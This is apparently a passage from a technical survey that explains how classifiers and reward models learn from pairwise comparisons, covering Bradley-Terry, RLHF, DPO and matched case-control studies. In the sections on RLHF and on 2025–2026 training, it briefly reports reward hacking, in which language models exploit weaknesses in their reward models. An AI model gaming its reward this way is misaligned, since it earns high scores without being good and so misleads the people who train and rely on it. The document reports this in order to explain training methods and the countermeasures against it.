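If the labeller keeps 84% of the pairs, the square root is 0.3, so π+ is either 0.2 or 0.8. Both values fit equally well because swapping the two classes leaves π+π- unchanged. The trainer therefore has to know which class is larger. This is often easy to know, as with a rare disease.

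The estimate of π+ is much less precise when the classes are nearly equal. Suppose the labeller looks at 10,000 pairs. If π+ is 0.2, a typical sampling error in K shifts the estimate by less than 0.01. If π+ is 0.5, the true value of K is 0.75, but a typical error could make the measured value 0.754, which gives estimates of 0.44 and 0.56. If the measured value is below 0.75, the formula has no solution.

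The method also fails if the labeller doesn't follow the model exactly. A labeller who orders every pair discards none, so K is 1 and the formula gives a prior of 0 or 1. A labeller who discards pairs that are too close to call also distorts K. Feng and colleagues mention the estimate but don't use it in their experiments.

Under the same model, the kept pairs also contain some information about the prior. By the earlier formulas for the two groups, an example that is certain to be positive appears among the losers π+ times as often as among the winners. It loses once for every five wins if π+ is 0.2, and four times for every five wins if π+ is 0.8, so the ratio would show which class is larger. But the trainer first has to find examples that can only be positive. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective* notes that the data do not determine the shares of positives in two such groups without some restrictive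 condition. If the labeller orders pairs by η instead, the clearest positives hardly ever lose, and the estimate of π+ falls towards zero whatever the true prior.

### Sorting first, then labelling near the boundary

Point labels are a more dependable source, and a trainer with a sorted list needs very few of them. Xu and colleagues designed a procedure that uses comparisons for the sorting and saves labels for finding the boundary:

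1. Sort the examples from least to most positive with Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, asking the labeller for each comparison it needs.
2. Divide the sorted list into groups of equal size.
3. Ask for the labels of a few random examples from the middle group and take a majority vote.
4. If the majority is positive, the boundary lies in that group or below it, so continue with the lower half of the list. If the majority is negative, continue with the upper half.
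5. When one group remains, give it its majority label. Mark every group above it positive and every group below it negative.

With 1,000 comments in 50 groups of 20, the search takes at most six votes. Each vote uses five labels, so the search needs at most 30 labels instead of 1,000. If all the answers are correct, the only mistakes are in the boundary group, which holds 2% of the comments.

However, sorting 1,000 comments takes about 11,000 comparisons, or roughly 11 for each label saved. The painting specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study took longer to compare two items than to rate one, so sorting would have taken them more time than it saved. Xu and colleagues are concerned with labels that are harder to obtain. Finding out whether a material has the right properties may require making it, and assessing a patient may require surgery, while an expert can quickly say which of two candidates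 looks more promising.

The full method sorts only some of the examples. It keeps a set of classifiers that still fit the evidence, draws new examples on which those classifiers disagree, and labels these with the procedure above. It then drops the classifiers that fit badly and repeats at finer precision. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the algorithm chooses its questions as it goes.

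The table shows how the number of questions grows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. ε is the target error, d is the VC dimension (the largest number of examples that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way), and θ measures how widely classifiers close to the best one disagree. The exponent κ is at least 1 and is larger when labels near the boundary are closer to coin tosses.

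| How labels go wrong | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Labels and comparisons together | Rate of wrong comparisons allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in any pattern, at a rate of order ε | dθ | constant | dθ | ε² |
| mostly near the boundary | dθ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) | θ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) + dθ | ε^(2κ) |

With comparisons, the number of labels no longer depends on d. A complicated classifier needs about as many labels as a single threshold on a sorted list, and Xu and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. In the first row, comparisons replace labels, but the total number of questions stays about the same. In the second row, the total also falls, because a product becomes a sum.

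The last column is the weak point. Only comparisons between a positive and a negative can count as wrong here, but very few wrong ones are allowed. Suppose a ranking is perfect except that a block of negatives, 5% of all examples, sits just above a block of positives of the same size. Only 0.5% of random pairs are in the wrong order, yet every threshold misclassifies at least 5% of the examples. Xu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the error is the square root of the rate of wrong comparisons. Mistakes scattered at random would cause less error than a block like this.

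In the thesis *Binary Classification from Uncertainty and Triplet Comparison*, Cui (2021) argues that sorting all the examples is unnecessary and proposes finding the boundary by asking labellers which of two examples they are less sure about. The example with the most uncertain label should lie close to η = ½. That is B on the first forum and D on the children's forum, so the answers would distinguish the two forums. Cui tested the idea in simulations and with people who judged handwritten characters and clickbait headlines. The labeller never gives a point label, but still needs a cut-off in mind to know which cases are borderline. Strict and lenient moderators would therefore give different answers, even if they agreed about which comment was worse.

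### Labelling many points with few questions

If comparisons follow a simple geometric rule, an algorithm can work out most labels without sorting the whole list. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies classifiers that label a point x positive when f(x) > 0, where f is a linear function plus a constant. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. The algorithm can ask for a point's label, or ask which of two points has the higher f. For film recommendations, it would ask whether someone liked a film, or which of two films they liked more.

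When the points lie along a line and the classifier is a single threshold, labels alone are enough. A binary search finds all n labels with about log₂ n + 2 questions. In the plane, an algorithm that can only ask for labels may have to ask about essentially every point. Kane and colleagues restore the logarithm by adding comparisons. In each round, the algorithm labels 30 random points and uses comparisons to find the positive point q that is closest to the boundary. It then takes the two neighbours of q, p and r, on the outline of the positive points. Any point x in the cone that opens from q through p and r can be written as

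x = q + a(p − q) + b(r − q), with a and b at least zero,

so that

f(x) = f(q) + a[f(p) − f(q)] + b[f(r) − f(q)].

Neither bracket can be negative, because q has the lowest value of f among the three points. So f(x) is at least f(q), which is positive, and the algorithm can label x as positive without asking for its label. It infers negative labels in the same way.

Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining points. A million points need about 20 halvings, so the algorithm should finish in about 40 rounds, or 2,400 questions.

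This doesn't carry over to three or more dimensions without further conditions. Kane and colleagues construct n points and n + 1 possible boundaries that all put the points in the same order of distance. One boundary makes every point negative, and each of the others makes a different single point positive. As with the two forums, comparisons can't distinguish these boundaries, so the algorithm has to check the points' labels one by one.

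Either of two conditions rules out such cases. The first is that each point can be written in a small number of bits, B, in which case the number of questions grows roughly as B log n. The second is that no point lies too close to the boundary. In d dimensions, if every point is within distance ρ of the origin and at least γ from the boundary, the number of questions grows roughly as d log(ρ/γ) log n. Even a tiny γ is enough, because the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ.

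Both results depend on what Kane and colleagues call the *inference dimension*. This is the smallest number k such that any set of k examples contains at least one whose label follows from the answers about the others. For a threshold on a line, k is 3. If three points have the same label, the middle one's label follows from the outer two. Otherwise, the middle point shares its label with one neighbour, whose label follows from the other two points. For lines in the plane, k is 5. If k is finite, about k log k × log n questions are enough to label n points. If k is infinite, the number of questions needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as 1/ε.

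*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) replaces the worst-case conditions with milder assumptions about how the points are spread, and shows that the reduction in questions depends on combining comparisons with a free choice of questions. If an algorithm can compare points but has to use a random sample, halving the target error ε roughly doubles the number of examples it needs. If it can choose its questions but only ask for labels, the number still grows as a power of 1/ε. If it can both compare points and choose its questions, halving the error adds only a fixed number of questions for a given number of dimensions. A company with an existing file of comparisons can get this benefit only if someone is available to answer new questions.

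The cone argument also works only if every answer is correct, because one wrong answer can give many points the wrong label. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, by Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), addresses this with an algorithm that approximately sorts a sample, then keeps a small set of points whose answers are very likely to be right. It draws inferences only from that set. It may leave some points unlabeled, but with high probability every label it gives is correct.

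### Turning a finished ranking into a classifier

Often the ranking already exists, and only the threshold between positive and negative remains to be chosen. Narasimhan and Agarwal analyse a method that labels n individual examples as positive or negative, sorts them by the model's score, tries the n + 1 possible thresholds, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes.

Their theorem says how good the result can be. Write r for the ranking's shortfall, meaning the highest possible AUC minus the model's AUC. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly and the threshold is the best one for the population, the classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible by at most

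√(8π+π- r).

With classes of equal size and an AUC 0.01 below the best possible, the excess is at most 14 percentage points. This limit is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the ranking approaches the best possible order. The theorem applies to any fixed ranking, including one learned from comparisons.

Choosing the threshold from n labeled examples adds a second term, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Its value is unhelpful when n is small, but it doesn't depend on how many features or parameters the model has, because the labels are used to choose only one number. Learning a complicated classifier from scratch would generally require many more labels.

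A similar result holds when the trainer calibrates the scores with *isotonic regression*. Suppose six examples, sorted by score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and gives the probabilities 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. With the best increasing function for the population, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and η is also at most √(8π+π- r).

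Narasimhan and Agarwal call these bounds "weak" because the right threshold for a ranking depends on the population, as it did on the two forums, so the trainer has to estimate it from data. The word doesn't refer to how loose the bounds are. They call the relationship between estimating η and classification "strong", because a model that estimates η well becomes a good classifier on any population if the trainer cuts it at one half.

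They tested the method on 4,601 emails, some of them spam, and 3,279 web page images, some of them advertisements. They trained a ranking on a third of the data, discarded that third, and used part of another third to set the threshold. When they had few labels for this step, setting a threshold on the existing ranking gave fewer errors than training a new classifier on the same labels. With more labels, training a new classifier worked better, because a threshold can't correct mistakes in the order. The rankings were trained on pairs built from labels on individual examples, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human comparisons.

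Keeping the ranking and the threshold separate is useful when standards change. Doctors' threshold for diagnosing a disease can drift, as it did in Moleta and colleagues' study. A hospital with a model that ranks photographs by severity could then keep the model and set a new threshold from a small batch of current diagnoses. It could also move the threshold if missing a case became more harmful than a false alarm.

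The new labels would bring back the disagreement about standards that comparisons were meant to avoid, but it would now affect one number, the threshold, rather than examples throughout the training data. The doctors could settle it by vote, or the hospital could set the threshold by policy.

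## How does a reward model learn from human preferences?

Reward models also learn from comparisons, but they usually don't need a cut-off, so training them is simpler than Feng and colleagues' method and doesn't require the class prior.

### From a choice to a score

Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" One response is "About 7 minutes for a soft yolk, or 10 for a firm one" and the other is "That depends on how you like your eggs". The person picks the first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such choices as ground truth, because labellers work under time pressure and may prefer a confident but wrong answer.

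The method was first developed for simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips. Contractors could choose the better clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. They typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula.

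Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method on OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once prevented this overfitting, and was also faster because the model only had to score each response once.

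The reward model is a modified language model. The trainer takes a model that already follows instructions and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the network processes the prompt and the response, and the trainer keeps only the number it outputs at the end.

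### Where the Bradley-Terry model comes from

Scores become predictions about people's choices through the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model from assumptions about annotators. Each response has a true score r that is the same for everyone, but each annotator misjudges it by some personal error b. The annotator prefers the first response if r₁ + b₁ is greater than r₂ + b₂. The Bradley-Terry model follows if all the errors are independent draws from the same *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

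An error from the standard Gumbel distribution is below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Write d for r₁ − r₂. The first response wins if b₂ is less than b₁ + d, which for a given b₁ has probability exp(−e^(−(b₁ + d))). To average this over b₁, we multiply by the density of b₁, which is e^(−b₁) exp(−e^(−b₁)), and integrate. Substituting u = e^(−b₁) turns the integral into

∫ e^(−u(1 + e^(−d))) du, from u = 0 to infinity,

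which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the errors follow a normal curve instead, the same argument gives Thurstone's model. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 under Bradley-Terry, and Thurstone's model gives 0.72 if we first divide the gap by 1.7 to match the units. Sun and colleagues say Bradley-Terry is popular because it fits better in practice and its mathematics is easier. Fang and colleagues also mention in its favor that it has the highest entropy among models that match on each item's average number of wins, which roughly means it assumes the least about everything else.

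This derivation assumes that each annotator always makes the same choice on a given pair, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. The same formula follows if annotators agree on average but each person's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. A predicted probability of 0.73 can therefore mean that 73% of people prefer the first response, or that each person would choose it 73% of the time.

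The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality between the two responses grows. But people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

### The loss

Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(winner's score − loser's score) over all the comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. Each comparison contributes

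−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the winner and y_l the loser.

This is the logistic loss from the forum example, applied to the difference between two scores instead of a single score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, such as a response's length and whether it answers the question. The difference in scores is then the same weighted sum of the differences in features, so training amounts to logistic regression on those differences. Sun and colleagues trace this version to work by Springall in 1973. The regression has no intercept, the constant that ordinary logistic regression adds to every score, because it cancels in the subtraction. The intercept would have helped to place a cut-off between good and bad responses.

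Suppose the reward model gives the two egg responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, and the result depends on which response the person picks.

| | Person picks the 1.2 response | Person picks the 0.2 response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to that choice | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Gradient weight | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The gradient weight is 1 minus the probability in the first row. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to this weight, so the model changes more when it gave the person's choice a low probability. If the gap were 5 and the person picked the higher-scoring response, the weight would be 0.007.

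Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2 and doesn't change any number in the table. Doubling both scores widens the gap to 2 and raises the probability of the expected choice to 0.88. Comparisons therefore determine the unit of the scale, since they show how often people disagree with the model, but not its zero.

This freedom is larger for a reward model than for a sports league. A league has one arbitrary constant for all its teams, provided that a chain of matches connects them. Responses to different prompts usually aren't compared with each other, so each prompt could have its own constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 6 and a response to another scores 1, the first isn't necessarily better.

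Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that responses written by the labellers averaged zero. This determines the constant that could be added to every score, but not the separate constants that could be added to the scores for each prompt.

### Why one comparison per response can be enough

The Bradley-Terry model works well in sports because teams play many matches. Public chatbot leaderboards use it the same way, treating each chatbot as a team. One leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe used 1.7 million comparisons to estimate only 130 scores, one for each model, and each model took part in about 26,000 comparisons on average.

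In reward-model data, by contrast, a response typically appears in only one comparison. N responses then give N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. Separate scores would also be useless here, because the recorded choice becomes more probable as the gap between a winner and its only opponent grows, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite for every pair. Ouyang and colleagues' rankings help only a little, because each response is compared with at most eight others, all answers to the same prompt. The trainer also needs scores for responses that don't exist yet.

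Reward models get around this by learning about features that many responses share. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one response that cites an invented source and one that doesn't, and the two are otherwise alike. The feature appears 1,000 times, even though each response appears only once. If people choose the response without the invented source in 880 of the pairs, the best estimate is that an invented source lowers the score by ln(880/120), or about 2 points. The model can then apply this penalty to any new response that cites an invented source. A neural network does something similar with features it has learned itself.

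Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can learn the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Its predicted probabilities of which response is preferred also approach the true ones. The network's input is an *embedding*, a fixed numerical summary of each prompt and response. The proof assumes that the embedding contains everything that matters to the true score, and that the score changes smoothly with the embedding.

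The result is more useful for justifying the method than for deciding how much data to collect. The guaranteed rate of improvement falls as the embedding gets longer, and language model embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. The guarantee is also weak for pairs in which one response is much more likely to be preferred. Mistaking a probability of 98% for 99% changes the estimated gap from 3.9 to 4.6, while mistaking 50% for 51% changes it by only 0.04. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

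Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could predict the preferences of people who had not supplied training data. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four, and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out labellers, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training data. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

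### Training a language model on the scores

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides standard RLHF into four stages: fine-tuning on example responses, collecting preferences, training the reward model, and reinforcement learning. The last stage trains the language model on its own responses to new prompts, without further human answers.

A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. If the language model moves too far from them, it can find responses that get high scores without being good, which is known as *reward hacking*. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. Training maximises the average of

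r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the language model's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence* between the two models, and β sets how much the drift costs.

Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution to this problem:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives only the two egg responses, equally often, and the scores are 1.2 and 0.2 as before. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better response 73% of the time, exactly as often as people prefer it. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.99%. Adding 5 to both scores again makes no difference.

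Labellers preferred the responses of Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The comparisons account for only part of this improvement, because the models had also trained on about 13,000 prompts with example responses, many of them written by the labellers.

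A simpler use of the reward model, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, but each answer takes as much computation as generating n responses. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this method to AI agents that operate a computer and have caused harm. People compared plans for repairing the harm, and a reward model trained on their choices selects among the plans a language model proposes.

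### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a trainer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

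−ln σ(β ln [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The language model's own probabilities now replace the scores. A response has a high implicit reward if the model has become more likely to give it than the starting model was. This shortcut is possible because the scores are only defined up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which also makes them hard to compare across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, each Bradley-Terry reward function has a language model that represents it, up to that constant.

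At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model becomes twice as likely to produce the winner and half as likely to produce the loser, the implicit gap is only 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Reaching a gap of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of about 22,000. When responses are hundreds of words long, small changes in the probability of each word can produce a change this large, because they multiply.

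The loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even if both responses become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. As with the reward model, the gradient weight is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

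In the DPO paper's tests of models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues. It is also much simpler to run, because the language model doesn't have to generate responses during training. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning a reward model can score whatever the language model currently produces.

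### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train on pairs of responses, but usually alongside other methods. They can often check answers automatically for mathematics and code. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using rules where they apply, and a reward model trained on human preferences for open-ended requests. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions. The Super model learned from several specialist models, and the one trained mainly with RLHF handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second.

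Some developers use Bradley-Terry reward models that others have published. *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends its training with reinforcement learning on 75,815 prompts from an older preference dataset. All the rewards come from an open reward model, not from the human choices in that dataset. According to the report, these scores are unbounded and noisy, and a higher score doesn't always mean a better response.

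Others have replaced the single score with a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons in writing about the responses before it judges them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models performed better on new material than Bradley-Terry models and were harder to exploit. The training data for the reward models of both Nemotron 3 Nano and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still includes human choices, taken from a public preference dataset called HelpSteer3. During reinforcement learning, Nemotron-Cascade 2 compares every pair of responses to a prompt.

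Generative reward models have not solved reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger language models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller. It also reports that reasoning helps, but substantial failures remain. NVIDIA responded by building a larger reward model from the Ultra model.

Several recent systems compare each new response with a fixed reference response. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a reward of 1, 0 or −1 for a response that is better than, similar to or worse than the reference. Nemotron 3.5 Super's specialist used responses from Google's Gemma 4 as the reference. *Echo-N1* (2025) tested two rewards based on the same reward model. With the raw score, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. With the probability of beating a reference response, hacking still began, but after about 4,000. The reference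 might help because the formula subtracts its score, which removes the prompt's arbitrary constant, and because a probability can't exceed 1, so there is little to gain from raising an already high score.

DPO is also still in use, sometimes without human choices. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs responses from a capable model with responses from a much worse one and labels the capable model's response the winner. The aim is to improve reasoning more than to match human taste. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar dataset, with winners from a model with 32 billion parameters and losers from one with 0.6 billion. Sun and colleagues' advice to compare similar responses doesn't apply here, because the pairs only have to show the direction of improvement, not the size of a gap. The first attempt with Instella-MoE lowered its accuracy on benchmarks, and the developers had to switch off two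 mechanisms that balance the load between parts of the network.

These reports come mostly from developers who release their models' weights, so they may not describe how companies train the strongest closed models.

A recent study shows how closely the result depends on what people prefer. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write explanations that help people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers collected 18,891 comparisons of explanations from 1,819 people, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on them, and used the models' combined score for reinforcement learning. The resulting explanations often pointed to a human author even when an AI had written the text.

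The comparisons provided almost no training signal for the reward model to do otherwise. When an AI had written the text and one explanation pointed to an AI while the other pointed to a human, people chose the one that pointed to an AI only 50.8% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.03.

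## When are the two the same problem?

A trainer who sees only winners and losers has to infer each example's hidden label for a classifier, or each response's hidden quality for a reward model. A labelling rule turns the hidden labels or qualities of a pair into a comparison, and the trainer's model has to invert that rule.

The two problems are the same when the labeller's rule produces comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the simplest case, the labeller compares two examples only if exactly one is positive, and prefers that one. The reward is then the log-odds that an example is positive, plus an unknown constant. The class prior determines the constant, which gives a classifier. Other plausible rules, including Feng and colleagues', lead to other link functions.

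### Four rules for picking a winner

Suppose someone draws two examples at random, x and x′, with class posteriors η and η′. Their labels are independent once we know the features. A labeller could pick a winner in any of these ways:

| Rule | If the labels match | If the labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| mixed pairs only | discards the pair | the positive wins |
| coin toss | tosses a coin | the positive wins |
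| discarding | the example drawn first wins | the positive wins if it came first, otherwise the labeller discards the pair |
| perfect order | the higher η wins | the higher η wins |

Discarding is Feng and colleagues' model. If their labeller swaps the (−,+) pairs instead of dropping them, the result is the coin-toss rule.

The labels differ with probability

D = η(1 − η′) + η′(1 − η).

Unless the labeller follows the perfect order, only these mixed pairs carry information. Among them, x is the positive example with probability η(1 − η′)/D, which equals ½ + (η − η′)/(2D). When the labels match, x wins half the time by chance. So if mixed pairs make up a share m of the comparisons between x and x′, then x wins with probability

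½ + m(η − η′)/(2D).

The rule determines m. Discarding removes half of the mixed pairs, leaving D/2 mixed pairs and 1 − D pairs with matching labels. The last column shows how often comment B from the forum (the plain insult, η = 0.55) beats comment C (the sarcastic remark, η = 0.40).

| Rule | Share of mixed pairs, m | Probability that x beats x′ | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed pairs only | 1 | ½ + (η − η′)/(2D) | 65% |
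| coin toss | D | ½ + (η − η′)/2 | 57.5% |
| discarding | D/(2 − D) | ½ + (η − η′)/(2(2 − D)) | 55% |
| perfect order | (does not apply) | 1 if η > η′ | 100% |

The same two comments, with the same probabilities of being offensive, therefore produce four different win rates. To recover η from win rates, a trainer has to know or guess the rule.

### Mixed pairs only: the Bradley-Terry model

If the labeller keeps only mixed pairs, x wins with probability

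η(1 − η′) / [η(1 − η′) + η′(1 − η)].

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − η)(1 − η′) turns this into o/(o + o′), where o = η/(1 − η) is the odds that x is positive and o′ is the odds for x′. The logarithm of the odds is logit η, so the probability is also

σ(logit η − logit η′).

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model gives each item a positive "strength", and the reward is the logarithm of that strength. Here the strength is the odds of being positive. B's odds are 1.22 and C's are 0.67, so B wins 1.22/1.89, or 65%, of their comparisons.

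The AUC counts the same pairs. Lukasik and colleagues write it with a weight of η(x)(1 − η(x′)) for each pair, and any scores that rank examples in the order of η maximise it. But the scores learned in training depend on the loss. *Bayes-Optimal Scorers for Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2014) finds that the best scorer is easy to work out in certain special cases but not obvious in general. The logistic loss on score differences is an easy case, because the best scores are logit η plus a constant. With the squared loss (1 − gap)², the best gap for a pair is (η − η′)/D, where D = η(1 − η′) + η′(1 − η). For examples with η of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the best gaps are 0.8 between neighbours and 0.98 between the extremes. No set of individual scores can produce these gaps, because the two gaps between neighbours add up to 1.6.

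Keeping only mixed pairs also removes differences in strictness between labellers. Hamilton and colleagues describe a derivation of the Bradley-Terry model from exam results, in which a candidate's log-odds of passing a test are the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. If exactly one of two candidates passed, the difficulty cancels, and the probability that it was a given candidate depends only on their abilities. The same reasoning applies to moderators flagging comments. If a moderator's strict standard for what counts as offensive lowers every comment's log-odds of being flagged by 2, B's chance of being flagged falls from 55% to 14%, and C's from 40% to 8%. But when exactly one of the two is flagged, the probability that it is B stays the same.

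| | Lenient moderator | Strict moderator |
|---|---|---|
| flags exactly one of B and C | 51% | 20% |
| B wins, mixed pairs only | 65% | 65% |
| B wins, coin toss | 57.5% | 53% |

The strict moderator provides fewer usable pairs, but they show the same preference for B. With coin tosses, the strict moderator's answers come closer to chance. Feng and colleagues' argument that comparisons remove differences in labelling standards therefore holds especially well under a rule other than their own.

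Hamilton and colleagues also get the same formula without discarding pairs with matching labels. They consider a sudden-death contest, in which two teams play rounds until one succeeds and the other fails. On the forum, a moderator could read fresh pairs of postings, one with B's wording and one with C's, until exactly one of the pair is offensive. If the moderator instead waits until one wording is ahead by three offensive postings, the odds between them are cubed, and B wins 86% of the time. This triples the log-odds, so the size of a reward partly reflects how much evidence the labeller gathered before answering.

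### The same formula in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use this model to study the causes of disease. In a matched case-control study, they pair someone who has a disease (the case) with a similar person who doesn't (the control), and ask how the two differ in their exposure to something, such as a drug. *Addressing data privacy in matched studies via virtual pooling* gives each pair's contribution to the likelihood as

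e^(βu₁) / (e^(βu₁) + e^(βu₀)),

where u₁ is the case's exposure, u₀ is the control's, and β is the change in log-odds for each unit of exposure. If βu is the reward, this is the Bradley-Terry probability that the case beats the control. Statisticians call the method *conditional logistic regression*.

Each matched set can have its own baseline risk, perhaps because its members are older. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* explains that conditioning on exactly one case per set removes these baselines from the likelihood. The constant for each prompt cancels in a reward model in the same way. The method also allows several controls for each case, which corresponds to a labeller picking the one offensive comment out of a larger group.

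In a *case-crossover* study, patients serve as their own controls. *The case-crossover design via penalized regression* describes pairs made up of a case period and a reference period for the same patient. If 40 patients took a drug only in the case period and 10 took it only in the reference period, the estimated odds ratio is 4, however prone each patient was to the disease. However, the pairs can't be used to estimate how likely anyone is to fall ill, because every pair contains one case by design. Epidemiologists accept this because they want to know the effect of the exposure, but a classifier also needs the probability of illness.

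### Coin tosses and discarding: other link functions

When ties are settled by a coin toss, the probability that x wins is a linear function of η − η′. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) uses the same linear link for systems that repeatedly show a user two options and learn from the choice. If the options have utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the user picks the second with probability (1 + v − u)/2. When each utility is either 0 or 1, the user always picks the better option and settles ties by a coin toss.

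Win rates are easy to interpret when the link is linear. An example with posterior η beats random opponents, whose posteriors average π+, with probability ½ + (η − π+)/2. On the forum, where π+ is 0.4, a comment that wins 57.5% of its comparisons has an η of 0.55. Ailon and colleagues also use the fact that an option's win rate against a fixed mix of opponents rises linearly with its utility, which lets standard algorithms designed for numerical rewards learn from wins.

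But no Bradley-Terry scores fit these win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If a beats b with odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c with odds of 3 to 1, a must beat c with odds of 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues trace this condition to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good and show that it implies the Bradley-Terry model. The condition is easy to check with three examples whose posteriors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

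| Rule | Odds, 0.9 beats 0.5 | Odds, 0.5 beats 0.1 | Product | Actual odds, 0.9 beats 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed pairs only | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| coin toss | 7/3 | 7/3 | 5.4 | 9 |
| discarding | 19/11 | 19/11 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

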